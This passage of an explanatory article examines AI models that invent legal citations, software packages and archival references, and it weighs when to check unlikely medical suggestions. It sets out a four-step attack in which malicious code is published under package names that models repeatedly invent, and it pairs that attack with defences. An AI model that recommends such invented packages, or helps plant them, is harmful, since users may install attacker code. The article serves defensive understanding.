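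In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, now collects court decisions about such filings. His database held 149 cases on 9 June 2025 and 690 by 16 December (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot*, 2025). By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

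Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 involving licensed lawyers. Those responsible most often used chatbots, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) notes that a separate British count reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026.

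The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, and thinks the total is fairly small.

The latest figures probably exaggerate the decline, because some cases take time to reach the database. The four 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, but the database held only 690 cases in mid-December 2025. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, Charlotin must have added about 250 of the older cases after mid-December. He will probably find more cases from late 2026 too.

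Still, the decline may be real, since lawyers are using AI more. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If more filings contain AI-written material while fewer cases involve invented citations, the share of AI-assisted filings with invented citations is falling even faster than the number of cases.

*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database, can't show how often models invent cases, because it mainly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody relied on invented material. It misses inventions that a lawyer removed before filing and those that neither the judge nor the other side noticed. It also doesn't show whether models invent more cases when asked about obscure points of law.

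UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that specialist legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. The tools it tested are now old, but web search also did not reduce GPT-5.2's errors on law in *HALLUHARD*.

Different legal errors need different checks. Hicks, writing for the Free Law Project, a nonprofit that publishes court records, matches each error with what can catch it:

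- To catch an invented case, look up the citation in a database such as the project's CourtListener.
- To catch a real case that doesn't support the argument, read the case.
- To catch a ruling that a later court overturned, use a citator, a service that tracks how courts have treated earlier decisions.
- To catch a concession or omission that harms the client, ask a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

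The first check is by far the easiest to automate. The project's software can compare every citation in a brief with more than 18 million citations. But as models invent fewer cases, the other errors will probably make up a larger share of the total. Hicks describes tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on rulings that courts had set aside. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change to court rules that covers two of these errors, requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate.

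### Package names that attackers can register

Programmers are likely to ask for rare packages when they use uncommon hardware or an old file format. If the model invents a package name, trying to install it usually produces an error message. But if an attacker has published harmful code under that name, the programmer may install that code.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*, measured how often models invent software packages. They gave each of 16 models about 19,000 questions about Python and JavaScript. They took some from popular Stack Overflow questions and had a model write the rest from descriptions of real packages, so that the test would include niche subjects.

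Researchers collected package names from the installation commands in each model's answers. They also asked the model which packages its code needed and which would help with the original question. They counted a name as invented if it wasn't in the programming language's main registry. *Nonsense and Malicious Packages*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named and open models 21.7%. Together, the models produced 205,474 different invented names.

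The models were among the best for programming in early 2024, so current models probably invent packages less often. Even a low rate could matter, though. If models recommend 20 million packages a day and invent only 0.1% of them, they invent 20,000 a day.

An attack takes four steps:

1. The attacker asks a popular model many programming questions and collects the package names in its answers.
2. They look up each name in the registry and keep those that don't exist but keep coming up.
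3. They publish harmful code under one of these names. The main registries for Python and JavaScript accept anonymous uploads without rigorous review, and almost anyone can claim an unused name.
4. They wait until another user asks a similar question, gets the same name and installs the package.

The second step is easy because many invented names recur. When Spracklen and colleagues repeated a prompt ten times, about 45% of the invented names came back every time, about 15% came back only some of the time, and about 40% never came back. Asking a model the same question twice is therefore a good way to catch one-off inventions but a poor way to catch the persistent ones, which are the most useful to attackers.

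Requests for rare packages are also easier for attackers to target. Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Importing Phantoms* that an attacker can ask a model about the specialist software or hardware a particular victim is likely to use. The attacker then needs to register only the package names the model invents for those requests.

Krishna and colleagues also found that how often models invent packages depends on the programming language. For GPT-4o, 1.8% of JavaScript prompts led to at least one invented package, compared with 3.5% for Python and 11.0% for Rust. Averaged over all 11 models, the figures were 14.7%, 23.1% and 24.7%, respectively. One likely reason is that models are trained on less Rust code. Another is that JavaScript's npm registry has about 3.4 million packages and Rust's has about 170,000, so a guessed name is more likely to exist in npm.

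If the second explanation is right, JavaScript is less safe than it looks. When a model guesses a package name that happens to exist, the test doesn't count it as invented, even though the package may do something else entirely. *Refusing the Impossible* put invented names in the prompt instead of waiting for models to produce them, and npm had the worst results.

The attack also defeats a simple check of the registry, because a package is listed there once an attacker has published it, as Spracklen told Communications of the ACM. A convincing description, documentation and source code page can then fool even a careful programmer.

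Krishna and colleagues also count a package as invented if it was first registered after the model's training data ends, because the model can't have learned about it. This suggests a better check for programmers, who can compare the same two dates. If a model without search recommends a package that appeared only after its training, the name matches a real package either by coincidence or because an attacker registered it as a trap. The check will become less useful as attackers' packages get into the training data of later models.

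Companies can go further by allowing installations only from their own list of approved packages and having someone review each addition. Spracklen and colleagues cut invented packages by more than 80% by training models further on examples without them, but the models then wrote noticeably worse code. Asking models to review their own suggestions looked more promising, since some, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek models, recognized invented packages with about 80% accuracy.

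### Requests to libraries and archives

In archives and libraries, the person who asks the model for a rare source often isn't the one who has to check it. A user can get an invented reference in seconds and send it to an archivist, who may spend hours looking for it. The Red Cross's warning about invented catalogue numbers and Sarah Falls's account of trying to prove that a unique record doesn't exist (both in the first section) come from institutions that receive such requests.

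When a catalogue is incomplete, a failed search leaves doubt about whether a reference is invented. Suppose half of the unfamiliar references that people send to an archive are real, and the catalogue lists 80% of the archive's real records. Of 100 such references, 10 real ones and 50 invented ones will have no match, so a reference with no match has a 17% chance of being real. If the catalogue listed 99.9% of real records, as a software registry might, the chance would be only 0.1%.

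Asking where a reference came from can be more informative than continuing to search. If, for illustration, 5% of chatbot references are real, one with no match in the catalogue has about a 1% chance of being real. A reference from a footnote in a scholarly book is much more likely to be real, and the footnote may contain other clues. Archives can therefore reasonably ask users where a reference came from before starting a long search.

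Models could also avoid the problem by giving less specific answers. A model that can't identify a particular letter may still be able to name the ministries or charities that would have corresponded about the subject and the archives that hold their papers. That gives a historian somewhere to start, without an invented catalogue number.

### When an unlikely suggestion is worth checking

Experts also fail to think of rare possibilities, so these errors don't by themselves show that professionals shouldn't ask models for rare answers. Most clinicians may see only a few patients with rare diseases in their careers, according to *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*. The same paper mentions a family who used ChatGPT, with clinical data from doctors, to identify a rare neurological disease that doctors had long misdiagnosed.

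One success shows that a model can suggest something useful that the experts have missed, but not how many other families followed a wrong suggestion. Whether an unlikely suggestion is worth having depends on how hard it is to find out if it's right.

Let p be the chance that a suggestion is right, V the benefit if it is, and C the harm if someone acts on a wrong one. By the same reasoning as Terven and colleagues' scoring rule, an unchecked suggestion is worth acting on only if:

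p > C/(C + V)

Now suppose a check costs k and always catches wrong suggestions. A wrong suggestion then costs only k, so checking is worthwhile if:

p > k/V

Suppose a correct diagnosis is worth $50,000 to a patient, treatment for the wrong disease does $20,000 of harm, and a blood test costs $200. Without the test, treatment is worthwhile only if the diagnosis is at least 29% likely. The test is worthwhile if the diagnosis is more than 0.4% likely. If a patient has a 2% chance of having the disease, the doctor shouldn't treat them for it but probably should order the test.

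Real checks make mistakes. If a check misses a share m of wrong suggestions, the threshold becomes:

p > (k + mC)/(V + mC)

If the blood test confirms 5% of wrong diagnoses, the threshold rises from 0.4% to about 2.4%, so the 2% suggestion no longer qualifies. A cheap check can justify asking for unlikely answers only if it is also fairly accurate. The value of k also has to include any risk from the check itself, which can be substantial for a biopsy.

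The same reasoning gives different results in the other fields. Reading a short ruling takes a lawyer perhaps half an hour, and the right one may decide the case, so even an unlikely suggestion can be worth looking up. An obscure package usually saves some programming time, but harmful code is hard to detect and can do damage that far outweighs the time saved. A programmer should therefore require a higher chance of success or choose a better-known package. A historian may think a 1% chance of finding a letter is well worth a search, but the archive has to do the work of searching.

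Users who want unlikely answers should ask for them, because models tend to return to common ones. A doctor could ask for several uncommon diseases that fit the symptoms and, for each one, a finding that would rule it out, so that the doctor has a way to check each suggestion.

### Matching the rules to the field

A company that deploys a model in one of these fields has to balance three kinds of failure: missing the rare answer, giving a wrong or invented one, and abstaining.

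| Field | Missing the rare answer | A wrong or invented answer | Abstaining | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Years without the right treatment | Needless tests or the wrong treatment | The doctor gets no new idea | A confirming medical test |
| Law | A weaker argument | Sanctions and harm to the client | More time on research | Looking up the case and reading it |
| Software | Extra programming | Possibly harmful code on the computer | Usually little | Publisher, registration date and code review |
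| Archives | A gap in the research | Hours of staff time | The user asks an archivist | The catalogue and the reference's origin |

Requiring sources makes the most sense in medicine and law, where the source can contain the evidence. The review *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases* recommends that, for now, systems like DeepRare find evidence and rank hypotheses for clinicians to review, instead of diagnosing patients on their own. But requiring a source for every claim can backfire if the model can't search, because it may invent the source as well. On the research questions in *HALLUHARD*, faulty citations were far more common without search.

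Developers can easily check that every case, article or package exists before the user sees it. They should handle a failed check differently in each field. Removing a package that isn't in the registry is nearly always right, but automatically removing an archival record or an obscure state court ruling could hide what the user needs. It would be better to warn the user that the system couldn't find the record or ruling.

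The confidence threshold should depend on who is asking as well as the field. A specialist who can order tests may want to see every disease with at least a 1% chance. A patient at home can't order most tests, and a long list may only frighten them, so a chatbot for the public should probably list fewer possibilities and explain which symptoms need a doctor's attention.

Expert review also has limits. With 22 false alarms for each real case, a reviewer who sees ten flagged patients a day will find a real case about every two or three days. After many false alarms, the reviewer may start to dismiss alerts too quickly. An expert who has never seen a disease may also reject a correct suggestion because it sounds wrong. Reviewers therefore need the evidence for and against each suggestion, and few enough suggestions to examine each one properly.

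Finally, an organization should test the system on its own rare cases. A hospital could use past patients' records, cut off before the diagnosis, and include people whose doctors suspected a rare disease but ruled it out. A law firm could use questions from closed cases that depended on a little-known ruling.

The number of patients needed to test the system depends on how the hospital plans to use it. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, showing that the false-alarm rate is below 1% takes about 300 patients without the disease and no false alarms. That could be enough for a specialist clinic where 1 patient in 20 has the disease. Screening the public for a disease that affects 1 in 2,000, with at most one false alarm per case, requires a false-alarm rate below 0.045%. Showing that takes about 6,700 patients without the disease, again with no false alarms.
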